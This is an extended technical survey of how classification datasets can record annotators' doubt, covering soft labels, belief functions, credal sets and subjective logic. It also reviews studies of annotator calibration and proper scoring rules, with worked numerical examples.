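With two classes and α = 0.1, label smoothing turns "dog" into (0.05, 0.95) for both the blurred photograph and the spaniel. With ten classes, it gives cat and lorry the same 0.01. In the two-class case, smoothing has the same average effect on the loss as randomly flipping 5 per cent of the labels, but without the randomness. Menon and colleagues describe smoothing as a trade-off in which the targets are made slightly wrong so that they vary less. This can improve a classifier, but it provides no information about which photographs are hard.

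The table gives the probability of dog to which a sufficiently flexible network converges under each method:

| Training target | Blurred photographs, best guesses | Blurred photographs, random draws | Clear photographs of dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label | 1 | 0.70 | 1 |
| Hard label with a weight of 0.7 | 1 | 0.70 | 1 |
| Hard label smoothed with α = 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| Soft label with the true probability | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1 |

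Weighting and softening also differ when an annotator has no idea which label is right. Some weighting schemes give a photograph zero weight at 50 per cent confidence, which removes it from training. A soft label of (0.5, 0.5) instead pulls the network towards an even split on every similar photograph. That split is correct if half of the animals in those photographs are dogs. If the annotator entered 0.5 because the picture failed to load, it is better to leave the photograph out, but the soft label is the same in both cases.

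## Answers that leave the class open: sets, belief functions and credal sets

An annotator whose picture failed to load can give it a soft label of (0.5, 0.5) because she has no idea what it shows. Another annotator, looking at a sharp photograph of an animal with a cat's ears and a dog's muzzle, can give the same label because she finds the evidence evenly balanced, although she has learnt a good deal about the photograph.

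Several kinds of label can distinguish these cases by assigning belief to a set of classes, such as {cat, dog}, without dividing it between the members.

### Naming several classes

The simplest answer of this kind is the candidate set, a list of the classes that an annotator considers possible. Thierry, Hoarau and colleagues (2022), in *Real bird dataset with imprecise and uncertain values*, asked crowd workers in France to identify birds in photographs. In four of their six campaigns, workers could tick several names and were told that this carried no penalty. Between 45 and 58 per cent of answers included more than one bird, with an average of two names. Workers also used the option sensibly. In one campaign, the ten species they could choose from included four kinds of crow and three kinds of tit, and only 33 answers mixed birds from different families.

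Beñaran-Muñoz, Hernández-González and Pérez (2018), in *Candidate labeling for crowd learning*, split each annotator's vote equally among the classes she names. If one annotator says "cat or dog", another says "dog or fox" and a third says "dog", then dog gets two votes and cat and fox get half a vote each. In one of their simulations, it took at least ten annotators who had to name a single class to match five who could name several.

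That result probably overstates the benefit of candidate sets. Each simulated annotator draws classes at random from her own beliefs, once for a single label and up to several times for a set. Real annotators give their best guess, so the single-label condition was harder in the simulation than it would be in practice.

Splitting the vote also brings back the original problem, because an answer of "cat or dog" becomes half a vote for each, just as it would if the annotator had found the evidence evenly balanced.

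### Putting belief on sets

The theory of belief functions, which the statistician Arthur Dempster began in the 1960s and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1970s, postpones the split. Write Ω for the set of all the classes. A mass function m gives each subset A of Ω a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers sum to one. The mass on {cat, dog} is belief that the animal is one or the other, with nothing to say which. Three quantities follow from it:

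- Belief, Bel(A) = Σ m(B) over the non-empty sets B that lie inside A. This is the evidence that directly supports A.
- Plausibility, Pl(A) = Σ m(B) over the sets B that overlap A. This is all the evidence that does not contradict A.
- Pignistic probability, BetP(k) = Σ m(A)/|A| over the sets A that contain class k. It shares each set's mass equally among its members, and gives an ordinary probability for use in a decision.

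If the only reliable evidence about a picture is that it shows some animal, the belief in "dog" is 0 and the plausibility is 1. With cat, dog and rabbit as the possible classes, some common answers look like this:

| Answer | Mass function | Bel(cat) | Pl(cat) | BetP(cat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Cat" | 1 on {cat} | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Probably a cat" | 0.67 on {cat}, 0.33 on Ω | 0.67 | 1 | 0.78 |
| "Cat or dog" | 1 on {cat, dog} | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
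| "The evidence for cat and dog is evenly balanced" | 0.5 on {cat}, 0.5 on {dog} | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "I don't know" | 1 on Ω | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |

With ten classes there are 1,023 non-empty sets, and nobody will fill in a form that long. Thierry and colleagues instead asked workers to tick names and then rate their certainty from 1 ("totally uncertain") to 7 ("totally certain"). The set that a worker ticked receives the mass

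w = (certainty − 1) / 6

and Ω receives the rest. "Probably a cat" in the table is a worker who ticks "cat" and chooses 5, "rather certain".

The formula is a convention, and it can distort what the annotator meant. Suppose an annotator choosing between cat and dog would bet on "dog" at 70 per cent. If 0.7 becomes the mass on {dog}, the remaining 0.3 goes to {cat, dog}. The pignistic probability splits that 0.3 equally between the two classes, so dog ends up with 0.85. A mass of 0.4 on {dog} would have given her 70 per cent. The formula also leaves no room for error when an annotator reports total certainty. In one campaign, 186 answers named a single bird with total certainty, and the formula gives each of them a mass of 1, although only 91 per cent were right.

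In two campaigns, Thierry and colleagues let workers revise their answers. A worker who had ticked several birds could narrow the choice, and one who had ticked a single bird without total certainty could widen it. In one campaign, workers accepted 352 of 1,066 invitations to narrow but only 88 of 461 invitations to widen. The original and revised answers together give a mass function on nested sets. Suppose a worker is "certain" that a bird is a carrion crow or a raven, and then narrows this to "raven" with a certainty of "neutral". With equal weight on the two answers, the masses are 0.42 on the pair, 0.25 on the raven and 0.33 on all ten species.

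Neither form can record evenly balanced evidence, which requires separate masses on {cat} and {dog}, because a worker can enter only one set or two nested sets. An annotator who sees equal evidence for a cat and a dog would tick both names, and so would one who knows only that the animal is one or the other. Belief functions can distinguish these two cases, but most of the labels people have supplied do not.

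### Measuring conflict and ignorance

Hoarau, Lemaire and colleagues (2023), in *Evidential uncertainty sampling for active learning*, use two measures for telling the cases apart. Discord is the amount of conflict in a mass function, and non-specificity is the amount of belief that rests on large sets:

D(m) = −Σ m(A) log₂ BetP(A)

N(m) = Σ m(A) log₂ |A|

BetP(A) is the total pignistic probability of the classes in A, and both measures are in bits. For two classes:

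| Label | Mass on cat, dog and {cat, dog} | BetP(dog) | Discord | Non-specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence evenly balanced | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 0, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 70 per cent dog, as a soft label | 0.3, 0.7, 0 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Some evidence for dog, the rest open | 0, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.60 |

Balanced evidence has one bit of discord and no non-specificity, and total ignorance has the reverse. An equally weighted sum of the two measures would hide this difference again, because it is one bit in both cases.

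Hoarau and colleagues also propose a way to split uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric parts. With two classes, the epistemic part is the smaller of the two plausibilities and the aleatoric part is the smaller of the two beliefs. Balanced evidence scores 0.5 on both, while "I don't know" scores 1 on the epistemic part and 0 on the aleatoric part.

### Dempster's rule and the nearest neighbours

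If one reliable annotator says "cat or dog" and another says "dog or fox", the animal must be a dog. Dempster's rule extends this reasoning to partial beliefs. It multiplies the masses of every pair of sets, one from each source, and gives the product to their intersection. Some pairs, such as {cat} and {dog}, have no class in common. The rule discards their products, which sum to κ, and scales up the rest:

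m(A) = [Σ m₁(B) · m₂(C)] / (1 − κ), over pairs with B ∩ C = A

Suppose one source puts 0.8 on cat and leaves 0.2 open, meaning that it rests on {cat, dog}. Combining this with a complete "I don't know" changes nothing, because every set's intersection with {cat, dog} is the set itself. Now combine it with a balanced 50/50 label from an annotator who deserves only half trust. Halving her masses gives 0.25 on cat, 0.25 on dog and 0.5 open. The products are 0.65 for cat, 0.05 for dog, 0.1 for the open set and 0.2 for contradictions. Dividing by 0.8 leaves

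cat 0.8125, dog 0.0625, open 0.125.

The pignistic probability of cat falls slightly, from 0.9 to 0.875. If a dataset had stored "I don't know" and the balanced label both as (0.5, 0.5), averaging either one with the first source's (0.9, 0.1) would have lowered the probability of cat to 0.7.

The best-known classifier built on this rule is a version of the k-nearest-neighbours method, which labels a new item by a vote among the k labelled examples most similar to it. Denœux (1995), in *A k-Nearest Neighbor Classification Rule Based on Dempster-Shafer Theory*, objected that the ordinary vote counts a distant neighbour as much as a close one. Giving closer neighbours heavier votes does not fully solve this, since an item unlike anything in the training set still gets a confident answer. Denœux treats each neighbour as a piece of evidence instead. Zhu, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Evidential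 Nearest Neighbours in Active Learning*, describe the steps:

1. Find the k labelled photographs nearest to the new one.
2. For each neighbour, put a mass of α · exp(−γd) on its class, where d is its distance, and leave the rest on Ω. The usual settings are 0.95 for α and, for γ, one divided by the average distance between training examples of that class.
3. Combine the k mass functions by Dempster's rule.
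4. Choose the class with the largest mass.

A neighbour in the same place contributes 0.95 to its class. One at the average distance contributes 0.35, and one three times as far away contributes 0.05. If all the neighbours are distant, most of the mass stays on Ω. The method also accepts neighbours whose labels are mass functions. Distance then shrinks all of a label's masses by the same factor and moves the difference to Ω.

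Zhu and colleagues give an example with five neighbours, two close to the new item and three further away. Four of the five belong to the second of two classes, but an annotator has mislabelled two of the distant ones, so three now carry the first class's label and an ordinary vote would get the item wrong. The evidential classifier gives the second class a mass of 0.81 and the first 0.05, with 0.14 left open between the two. A vote weighted by closeness would also have chosen correctly, but it would not have shown how much was left open.

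In tests on eight datasets, three of them artificial, the evidential classifier matched or outperformed the ordinary one in nearly every case, but the confidence intervals often overlapped. Zhu and colleagues call the results modest. They introduced labelling errors at random and gave the classifier no information about annotators' doubt, so the tests measure its robustness to wrong labels.

### Strong conflict and shared evidence

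Lotfi Zadeh gave the standard criticism of Dempster's rule around 1980, using an example with two doctors. In a version with animals, one expert puts 0.99 on cat and 0.01 on fox, while another puts 0.99 on dog and 0.01 on fox. The only combination that isn't contradictory is fox with fox, which has a product of 0.0001. After rescaling, the rule gives fox a belief of 1, although both experts thought fox very unlikely.

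Defenders reply that the fault lies in the inputs. Each expert has completely ruled out the other's favourite, so if both are fully reliable, only the fox remains possible. Multiplying ordinary probabilities gives the same answer. One remedy is to allow for experts being wrong. If each deserves 95 per cent trust, the first expert's masses become 0.9405 on cat, 0.0095 on fox and 0.05 left open, and the second expert's masses change in the same way. Combining the two then gives cat and dog about 0.48 each and the fox 0.01. Another remedy is to skip the rescaling and keep the contradictory mass, here 0.9999, as a warning that something is wrong with the sources or the list of classes.

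These replies deal with conflict, but the rule also assumes that the sources are independent. If ten annotators look at the same blurred photograph, and each puts 0.4 on dog and leaves 0.6 open (which matches a 70 per cent bet on dog), the rule multiplies the open masses to get 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.006, so the combined belief in dog is 0.994. But if all ten rely on the same smudge that looks like a snout, the rule counts one piece of evidence ten times, a mistake that Dawid and Skene's method also makes. For sources that are not independent, Hoarau and colleagues offer a plain average of the mass functions, which would leave dog at 0.4. The average would also stay at 0.4 if the ten annotators had noticed different clues, when the combined belief should be higher.

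### Choosing what to label next

Hoarau and colleagues set out to give active learning access to annotators' doubt. Ordinary uncertainty sampling, they argue, cannot tell a label from someone who "has hesitated for a long time" from one that someone gave without any doubt. Their program trains Denœux's classifier, which outputs a mass function for every unlabelled item, and asks about the item with the highest value of

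U = λN + (1 − λ)D

A large λ sends the program to regions where little is known, and a small λ sends it to places where the evidence conflicts.

They illustrate the method on Credal Dog-2, a set of 200 photographs of Brittanys and beagles. Annotators were allowed to name both breeds and state how certain they were. These labels record the doubt that annotators stated, not their hesitation, although Thierry and colleagues' bird files also include response times and every box that workers ticked and unticked.

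The main experiment covers Dog-2 and 14 standard datasets, and was repeated 100 times on each. The program labels items one at a time, up to 60 per cent of the dataset, and the score is the area under the curve of accuracy against the number of labels. With λ at 0.2, the method had the highest score on ten datasets and tied on one. On Dog-2 it scored 94.10, against 93.06 for uncertainty sampling and 90.94 for random choice. To reach 99 per cent of the accuracy achieved with all the Dog-2 labels, the new method needed 18 per cent of them and uncertainty sampling needed 38 per cent.

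The gap on Dog-2 was statistically significant, as were the gaps on three other datasets. On the remaining eleven, the best two methods did not differ significantly. Hoarau and colleagues also seem to have chosen λ = 0.2 by comparing values on the same 15 datasets, which makes the result somewhat optimistic, though 0.3 and 0.4 did about as well.

The experiment provides little evidence about the value of recording doubt. Only Dog-2 has human labels that record doubt. The other 14 datasets have hard labels, so all their non-specificity comes from the distances between items. On Dog-2, the rival strategies used the same classifier and labels, and differed only in how they chose the next item to ask about. The experiment did not include a classifier trained on hard labels for the same photographs, so it did not test whether the richer labels helped.

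At the best value of λ, 0.2, an item with evenly balanced evidence scores 0.8 and an item about which nothing is known scores 0.2. The program therefore selects items mainly for conflict and gives little weight to the ignorance that belief functions were meant to add. This weighting may work best partly because non-specificity has two causes. It is high where there are no labelled examples nearby, in which case a new label would help. It is also high where annotators have already answered "I don't know", and asking the same people again would probably not help.

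The data for a direct comparison exist. *Credal Dog-4* (Hoarau, Thierry and colleagues, 2023) has 400 photographs in four classes. Each photograph has its true class, a doubtful label, and a hard label collected in a separate campaign. The same project produced *Credal Dog-7*, with 700 photographs in seven classes, and *Credal Bird-10*, with 200 in ten. All three are small for image classification datasets.

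### Sets of probability distributions

A mass function can also be read as limits on an ordinary probability. If a mass of 0.4 is assigned to dog and 0.6 is left open, the probability of dog lies between the belief, 0.4, and the plausibility, 1. Buying and selling prices of 60p and 80p for the £1 ticket on dog correspond to masses of 0.6 on dog, 0.2 on cat and 0.2 open. The probability distributions within such limits form a credal set, a convex set that the evidence leaves possible. A hard or soft label is a credal set with one member, and "I don't know" is the set of all distributions.

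With more than two classes, credal sets can represent some statements that mass functions cannot. One example is "It is more likely to be a cat than a dog, but it might be a rabbit." The closest mass function limits the probability of dog to at most 0.5, but it still allows probabilities of 0.1 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.6 for rabbit, which make dog more likely than cat.

A network that outputs one distribution needs a rule for computing its loss against a set of distributions. Destercke describes an optimistic rule, which uses the smallest loss over the set, and a pessimistic rule, which uses the largest. In Destercke's example of logistic regression on set-valued labels, the two rules produce perpendicular class boundaries.

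According to Destercke, the optimistic rule lets a fully open label leave the model alone, since some distribution in the set always matches the prediction. This is true when the loss is the divergence D(q‖p), but not when it is cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is linear in the label, so its minimum lies at a hard label, namely the class that the network already favours. Suppose a network gives dog 0.6 and the annotator has answered "I don't know":

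| Treatment of "I don't know" | Push on the score for dog | Where the network settles |
|---|---|---|
| Soft label (0.5, 0.5) | Down by 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Pessimistic rule | Down by 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Optimistic rule with cross-entropy | Up by 0.4 | 1 |
| Optimistic rule with divergence | None | Stays at 0.6 |

An annotator's honest "I don't know" can therefore make a network more confident, less confident or neither, depending on how the training code handles it.

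Some of these losses also take a lot of computation. Campagner (2023) studied labels that give each class a degree of possibility in *Learning from Fuzzy Labels*. This format includes candidate sets and the nested answers about birds. He proved that minimising the natural extension of the loss to such labels is computationally hard in general. Nearest-neighbour methods are fast but can need exponentially more examples for the same guarantee. In his experiments, a less computationally demanding method reached similar accuracy by repeatedly sampling ordinary labels from the possibilities and training a group of classifiers on them.

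### A classifier with a pessimistic and an optimistic output

Wang and Chau (2026), in *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation*, keep the computation easy by using one simple type of credal set. "At least 70 per cent cat" allows every distribution that gives cat 0.7 or more. In general, if j is the best-supported class and α its share,

Q = { q : qⱼ ≥ α }

Their network has a shared body and two outputs, or heads. The pessimistic head trains on the least favourable distribution in the set, which places the spare probability, 1 − α, on that head's own least probable class. The optimistic head trains with the spare probability on its own most probable class. The prediction is the average of the two heads, and the distance between them measures how much the labels left unresolved.

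Wang and Chau prove a bound on the averaged prediction's true loss. With probability at least 1 − δ, it exceeds the lowest loss available to an ordinary network of the same design by no more than

4ℜₙ + 2B√(ln(2/δ)/2n) + η + L · E[1 − α(X)]

Here n is the number of examples, ℜₙ measures how flexible the network is, B is the largest possible loss, and η is how far training fell short of its optimum. The final term is the penalty for imprecision, and more examples do not reduce it. L is the largest difference between one prediction's losses under different classes. If the network's raw scores stay between −5 and 5, L is 10, and an average α of 0.95 allows an extra loss of 0.5 nats. That is large for a classifier, so the bound is more useful for showing which quantities matter than for predicting performance.

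The guarantee also requires every credal set to contain the true distribution. A label of "at least 70 per cent cat" meets this requirement if the true probability is 70 or 90 per cent, but not if it is 65 per cent. An overconfident annotator therefore removes the guarantee, although caution makes the penalty larger.

No annotator in the experiments made a statement of this kind. Wang and Chau built the human credal labels from votes, chiefly those in CIFAR-10H, and set α to the winning class's share. That share is only an estimate of the class's true probability, so it can be too high to serve as a lower limit. If the true probability is 0.7 and the votes are independent draws, the share among a picture's fifty or so votes will exceed 0.7 about 45 per cent of the time, and the set will then exclude the true distribution. Wang and Chau acknowledge that labels built from a finite number of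 annotations may not satisfy their assumption.

They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on the 10,000 CIFAR-10H pictures and tested it on 10,000 others, ten times over. The rival methods learned from the vote shares as soft labels. Some of the results, in per cent, were:

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy when allowed to reject | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-headed classifier | 87.0 | 2.9 | 97.1 | 86.0 |
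| Ensemble of five networks | 87.0 | 4.3 | 96.9 | 77.6 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 85.6 | 0.9 | 96.6 | 71.0 |
| DAPPr | 86.6 | 6.9 | 97.2 | 68.3 |

Monte Carlo dropout runs one network several times with parts of it switched off at random, while DAPPr, a recent method, needs only one run. The third column averages accuracy over different rates of rejecting the most uncertain pictures. The balanced score rescales the other three measures so that in each run the best method gets 100 and the worst gets 0, then averages them.

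The two-headed classifier clearly has the best balanced score, but that score depends on which methods are compared. On the separate measures, it ties on accuracy, comes a close second on rejection and is less well calibrated than Monte Carlo dropout. It also needs much less computation than five networks. The other methods differ from it in design as well as in their labels, so the table can't show how much of its advantage comes from the credal labels.

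The formulas suggest that credal labels can discard useful information. Suppose 70 per cent of the votes say "cat", 30 per cent say "dog" and nobody says "lorry". The credal label keeps the 70 per cent for cat but lets the rest go to any class, so it loses the information that dog was the only alternative chosen. If both heads reach their lowest loss, the pessimistic one gives cat 0.7 and each of the other nine classes 0.033, while the optimistic one gives cat 1. Their average is 0.85 for cat and 0.017 each for dog and lorry. If dogs make up 30 per cent of such pictures, the average loss is 1.34 nats, compared with 0.61 for a network that has learned the vote shares.

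The distance between the heads in this example is 0.3, the winning class's shortfall from a unanimous vote. One minus the highest probability from an ordinary network trained on the vote shares would give the same figure. Wang and Chau's CIFAR-10H table does not include that comparison. Real networks will not reach these limits exactly, and most CIFAR-10H pictures are clear enough that the votes are nearly unanimous, so losing the runner-up class may have had little effect on the test.

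### Doubt as an amount of evidence

*Subjective Logic Encodings* uses a format closer to probability theory. An annotator's opinion consists of a belief bₖ for each class, an amount of uncertainty u, and base rates aₖ that apply in the absence of evidence. The beliefs and u sum to one. Each opinion corresponds to a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over probability vectors, with the parameters

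αₖ = 2bₖ/u + K·aₖ

for K classes. The average probability of class k is bₖ + u·aₖ. With two classes and equal base rates, "I don't know" has parameters (1, 1), which make every probability of dog equally credible. Strong but balanced evidence, such as beliefs of 0.45 each and an uncertainty of 0.1, has parameters (10, 10). Both average 0.5, but the standard deviation is 0.29 for ignorance and 0.11 for balanced evidence.

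The method turns an annotator's hard or soft label into beliefs by multiplying it by 1 − u, where u is her uncertainty. It can then scale the beliefs by her reliability and move the remainder to u. It combines different people's opinions by adding up their evidence. Ten annotators who each have a belief of 0.4 in dog and an uncertainty of 0.6 give a combined average probability of 0.93, where Dempster's rule gave a belief of 0.994. Zadeh's two experts would come out close to an even split between cat and dog, provided that each has a little uncertainty. The results differ because Dempster's rule identifies the single class that fits all the evidence, whereas a Dirichlet distribution estimates proportions. Proportions describe a hundred readers of an ambiguous sentence more naturally than one animal that is either a cat or a dog.

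In simulations with ten annotators and five classes, the encodings recovered the true labels with an average F1 score of 0.80 across different levels of reliability, compared with 0.60 for voting. The F1 score combines missed and false identifications. But the encodings, unlike voting, could use the confidence and reliability figures behind the simulated errors. After a filter had removed unreliable annotations, the encodings scored 0.87 and voting scored 0.84.

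The results on real data were mixed. On CIFAR-10S, a set of small images whose annotators stated probabilities, the encodings scored 0.649 and ordinary training on the soft labels scored 0.661. The encodings did slightly better than ordinary training on a set of medical sentences and worse on two other text datasets. None of the four datasets recorded confidence, reliability and disagreement together, so the format's main advantage has not been tested on human labels.

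### Whether one distribution is enough

A Bayesian can object that these representations are unnecessary, because a decision needs only one probability distribution. Suppose a vet must decide whether to give an animal a drug that is safe for dogs and harmful to cats. Given how harmful each mistake would be, the right choice depends only on the probability that the animal is a dog, so the annotator with balanced evidence and the annotator with the blank screen should lead to the same prescription. Users of belief functions seem to concede this when they convert their masses to pignistic probabilities before deciding.

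Philippe Smets, who developed the pignistic probability, replied that beliefs should stay as belief functions while evidence is still arriving, and become probabilities only when someone has to act. In the worked example of Dempster's rule, "I don't know" left the combined belief unchanged, which supports his view over averaging but not over Bayes' rule. Under Bayes' rule, an annotator who learned nothing contributes a likelihood of one for every class, which also leaves the result unchanged.

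A stronger reply is that an equal split depends on the list of classes. If the form offers "cat" and "dog", an annotator who has no idea which is right gives cat a probability of a half under an equal split. If it offers "cat" and five breeds of dog, the same ignorance gives cat a sixth. The belief and plausibility of cat are 0 and 1 on either form. A Bayesian can replace the equal split with the known shares of cats and dogs in the collection, as subjective logic does with its base rates. This works well when somebody knows the shares, but without them the pignistic probability changes with the list just as an equal split does.

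The two 50/50 cases also call for different actions when the vet can wait. Reloading the blank picture will probably settle the question, but looking again at the sharp, ambiguous one will not. Probability theory can represent this difference too, by modelling what a second look would reveal. After reloading, the probability of dog will probably move close to 0 or 1, while for the ambiguous animal it will stay near 0.5. The Bayesian is therefore right that probabilities are enough, but the model needs more than one number per class. A dataset that stores only (0.5, 0.5) for each picture doesn't show which one to reload.

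## Can an annotator's doubt be measured and trusted?

Soft labels, belief functions and credal sets all start from what an annotator reports about her own doubt. If she enters a confidence of 0.9 for photographs she labels correctly only 70 per cent of the time, whichever format is used will contain her overconfidence. *Label Uncertainty for Ultrasound Segmentation* (2025), which studied outlining structures in ultrasound scans, found that graded uncertainty can help training if it is properly calibrated.

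### Ranking and calibration

Stated confidence can be useful in two ways. It may rank items correctly, so that the annotator is right more often when she feels surer, and its numbers may match how often she is right. Suppose three annotators each label a pile of photographs, half of them clear and half blurred, and each is right on 90 per cent of the clear ones and 70 per cent of the blurred ones:

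| Annotator | Stated for clear photographs | Stated for blurred photographs | Ranks correctly | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.9 | 0.7 | yes | yes |
| Beth | 0.99 | 0.9 | yes | no |
| Carol | 0.8 | 0.8 | no | yes |

Beth's numbers are too high, but they are good enough for choosing which photographs need a second opinion, and a formula fitted to verified answers could correct them. Carol is perfectly calibrated, because she is right on 80 per cent of her photographs overall, but her numbers do not show which photographs were blurred, so no formula can recover that from them.

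### The psychology of overconfidence

To study calibration, psychologists typically ask people a question, such as whether the Suez Canal or the Panama Canal is longer, and then ask for the probability that their answer is right. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips reviewed this research in *Calibration of Probabilities*. According to *The Effects of Gender and Instructions*, the main finding is that people are usually overconfident on moderately difficult questions. When they state a probability of 0.9, they are typically right about 75 per cent of the time.

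Lichtenstein and Fischhoff reported in 1977 that people were overconfident on sets of two-choice questions where they got fewer than about 75 per cent right, and underconfident on easier sets. Soft labels based on annotators' stated confidence may therefore be overconfident on hard items, where they are supposed to be most useful.

Part of the pattern may come from imprecise reporting. Suppose Anna knows which photographs are clear but enters the wrong one of her two confidence figures one time in five. She will be right on 86 per cent of the photographs she marks 0.9 and on 74 per cent of those she marks 0.7. She looks overconfident at the higher figure and underconfident at the lower, although her average confidence exactly matches her overall accuracy.

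The textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* cites evidence that expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and weather forecasters show little or no overconfidence. These experts regularly find out whether they were right, but most annotators never do, so there is little reason to expect annotators to show as little overconfidence.

### What studies of annotators found

*dopanim* (Herde, Huseljic and colleagues, 2024) is probably the largest test on a classification task. In it, 20 student assistants tried to identify easily confused animals, such as jaguars, leopards and cheetahs. The photographs covered 15 species in four groups, and the correct answers came from iNaturalist, a website where several naturalists had confirmed each sighting. For each photograph, the assistants set a slider for every species to show how likely it was compared with the others. They gave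 52,795 answers, and the species they rated most likely was correct about 67 per cent of the time.

Taken together, the annotators were more accurate when they stated higher probabilities, but they were overconfident at the top of the scale. This may be partly because the researchers rescaled each set of sliders to sum to one. Someone who moved the leopard slider halfway and left the rest at zero was recorded as 100 per cent sure, which she may not have meant.

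Individual results varied much more than the average suggests. For some annotators, higher confidence reliably meant higher accuracy, while for others the stated probabilities were close to useless. An annotator's score on a short wildlife quiz and how consistently she labelled photographs shown twice also correlated strongly with her accuracy, and both can be measured without asking how sure she is.

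The stated probabilities still contained information that hard labels would have lost. In one test, Herde and colleagues trained a classifier on a single answer per photograph, choosing a wrong answer wherever an annotator had given one. Using the slider values instead of hard labels raised accuracy by 9 percentage points. With one answer per photograph, there were no other answers to weigh it against, so the gain presumably came from the probability annotators had given to other species. With all five or so answers per photograph, the gain was only 0.8 points.

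Humblot-Renaux, Ismiroglou and Pedersen (2026) report a less encouraging result in *A Multi-Annotator Study of Segmentation Noise and Uncertainty in Turbid Underwater Images*. For their dataset, TUBcertainty, they asked 104 volunteers to outline objects in underwater photographs and rate their confidence in each outline from 0 to 100 per cent. The photographs showed five scenes, each in clear, cloudy and very murky water. Because the objects had not moved, outlines drawn on the clear pictures could serve as the correct answers for the murkier ones.

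The researchers compared each confidence rating with the overlap between the volunteer's outline and the correct one. In clear and cloudy water, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.26. This means that if two outlines are picked at random, the one with the higher confidence is better about 63 per cent of the time, ignoring ties. In very murky water the correlation was −0.01, so volunteers' confidence was no better than chance at showing which of their outlines were good. They did report lower confidence as the water got murkier, so they knew they were seeing less.

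Discarding low-confidence outlines did not improve the average volunteer's result at any threshold, because too many of the discarded outlines were good. Agreement between volunteers was a much better guide to an outline's quality, although it could not recover objects that nearly everyone had missed. A volunteer may be sure that she sees a mug but unsure where its edge is, so the result does not transfer directly to class labels such as "cat" and "dog".

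Confidence also depended on what volunteers had seen before. Those who saw the murkiest picture first reported an average confidence of about 55 per cent on it, compared with about 30 per cent for those who had seen clearer ones first, but the first group's outlines were worse. Seeing a clear scene first apparently showed people how much they were missing. Clutter also lowered confidence, which averaged 78 per cent for a colour chart in the simplest scene and 55 per cent for the same chart in the most complex one.

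### Percentages, scales, "unsure" and second choices

A percentage is the only common form of answer that a researcher can check directly for calibration, but people find percentages hard to use. Oyama, Baba and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Integration of Crowdsourced Labels Using Workers’ Self-reported Confidence Scores*, cite a study of test questions in which more than 60 per cent of the stated probabilities were either 0 or 100 per cent. The study also reported that people needed training to express their confidence properly as a probability. Percentages also take longer to enter, as the makers of CIFAR-10S found.

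A rating scale is quicker, but a rating such as "rather certain" has no fixed meaning. Ratings can rank one person's answers by certainty, but comparing two people's ratings requires knowing how each uses the scale. Turning ratings into probabilities also requires verified answers.

An "unsure" button is simpler still. Aalborg University's *A Multi-Annotator Image Dataset for Benthic Habitat Classification (JAMBO)* has six annotators' labels for pictures of the seabed, with the classes "sand", "stone" and "bad". The last is for pictures too poor to label confidently, and each annotator has to decide how confident is confident enough. Suppose one annotator needs to be 60 per cent sure and another 90 per cent. If both think a picture is 70 per cent likely to show sand, the first labels it "sand" and the second labels it "bad". The "bad" label also doesn't record that the second annotator leaned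 towards sand.

Letting annotators add a second choice keeps that information. Chang, He and colleagues tested this in *DualLabel* with 24 crowd workers, who identified dog breeds from a list of twelve. On a hard set of 60 pictures, workers who could add a second breed took 9 minutes 36 seconds on average, against 12 minutes 25 seconds for those limited to one. On an easy set, workers with the second option took longer, 11 minutes 39 seconds against 7 minutes 49, but the difference was not statistically significant. For each set, the two forms went to different groups of twelve people, which may explain some of the difference in speed.

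Workers added a second breed to about two thirds of the pictures in both sets, so the presence of a second choice is a poor guide to how hard a picture was. The second choices clearly contained some knowledge, however. Chang and colleagues call them unreliable because only 12 per cent were correct, but that is too harsh. A second choice can be correct only when the first is wrong, which happened about 29 per cent of the time, and picking at random from the other eleven breeds would have been right on less than 3 per cent of pictures.

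### Paying for honest doubt

An annotator who earns a fixed amount per picture gains nothing by reporting her doubt accurately. One solution is to check some of her answers and deduct a penalty that depends on the probability she stated. Under the quadratic scoring rule, also known as the Brier score, an annotator who gives dog a probability of r pays (1 − r)² if the animal is a dog and r² if it is a cat. If she believes that a dog is 70 per cent likely, her expected penalty is

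0.7(1 − r)² + 0.3r² = 0.21 + (r − 0.7)²

The second term is zero only when she states what she believes. Honesty costs her 0.21 on average, and claiming certainty costs 0.30. Rules with this property are called proper. Many natural-looking rules lack it, including a simple linear penalty of 1 minus the probability given to the correct class:

| Stated probability of dog | Quadratic penalty | Logarithmic penalty | Linear penalty |
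|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

The linear rule pays the annotator more, on average, if she exaggerates her confidence. The logarithmic rule, which is the cross-entropy loss used in training, is proper but imposes an infinite penalty when she claims certainty and is wrong. The quadratic rule avoids that penalty but gives her only a weak incentive to correct small departures from the honest answer. If the largest possible penalty is 10p, reporting 0.8 when she believes 0.7 costs her a tenth of a penny on average, so she has little reason to think carefully about which to report.

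A proper scoring rule rewards annotators for reporting what they believe, but those beliefs may still be poorly calibrated. An annotator who is 90% sure when she should be 70% sure will still enter 0.9. Seeing her penalties might teach her to lower her figures, as regularly seeing outcomes seems to help weather forecasters. The rule also encourages sincere answers only if she cares solely about her average pay. If she dislikes risk, she will move her answers towards 0.5, where the penalty is the same whatever the animal turns out to be.

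The checks need verified answers, and a majority vote is a poor substitute. If ten annotators each think a blurred photograph is 70 per cent likely to show a dog, they will all vote "dog". An annotator who expects this should enter a probability near 1 instead of 0.7, because the payment rule would reward her for predicting her colleagues' votes.

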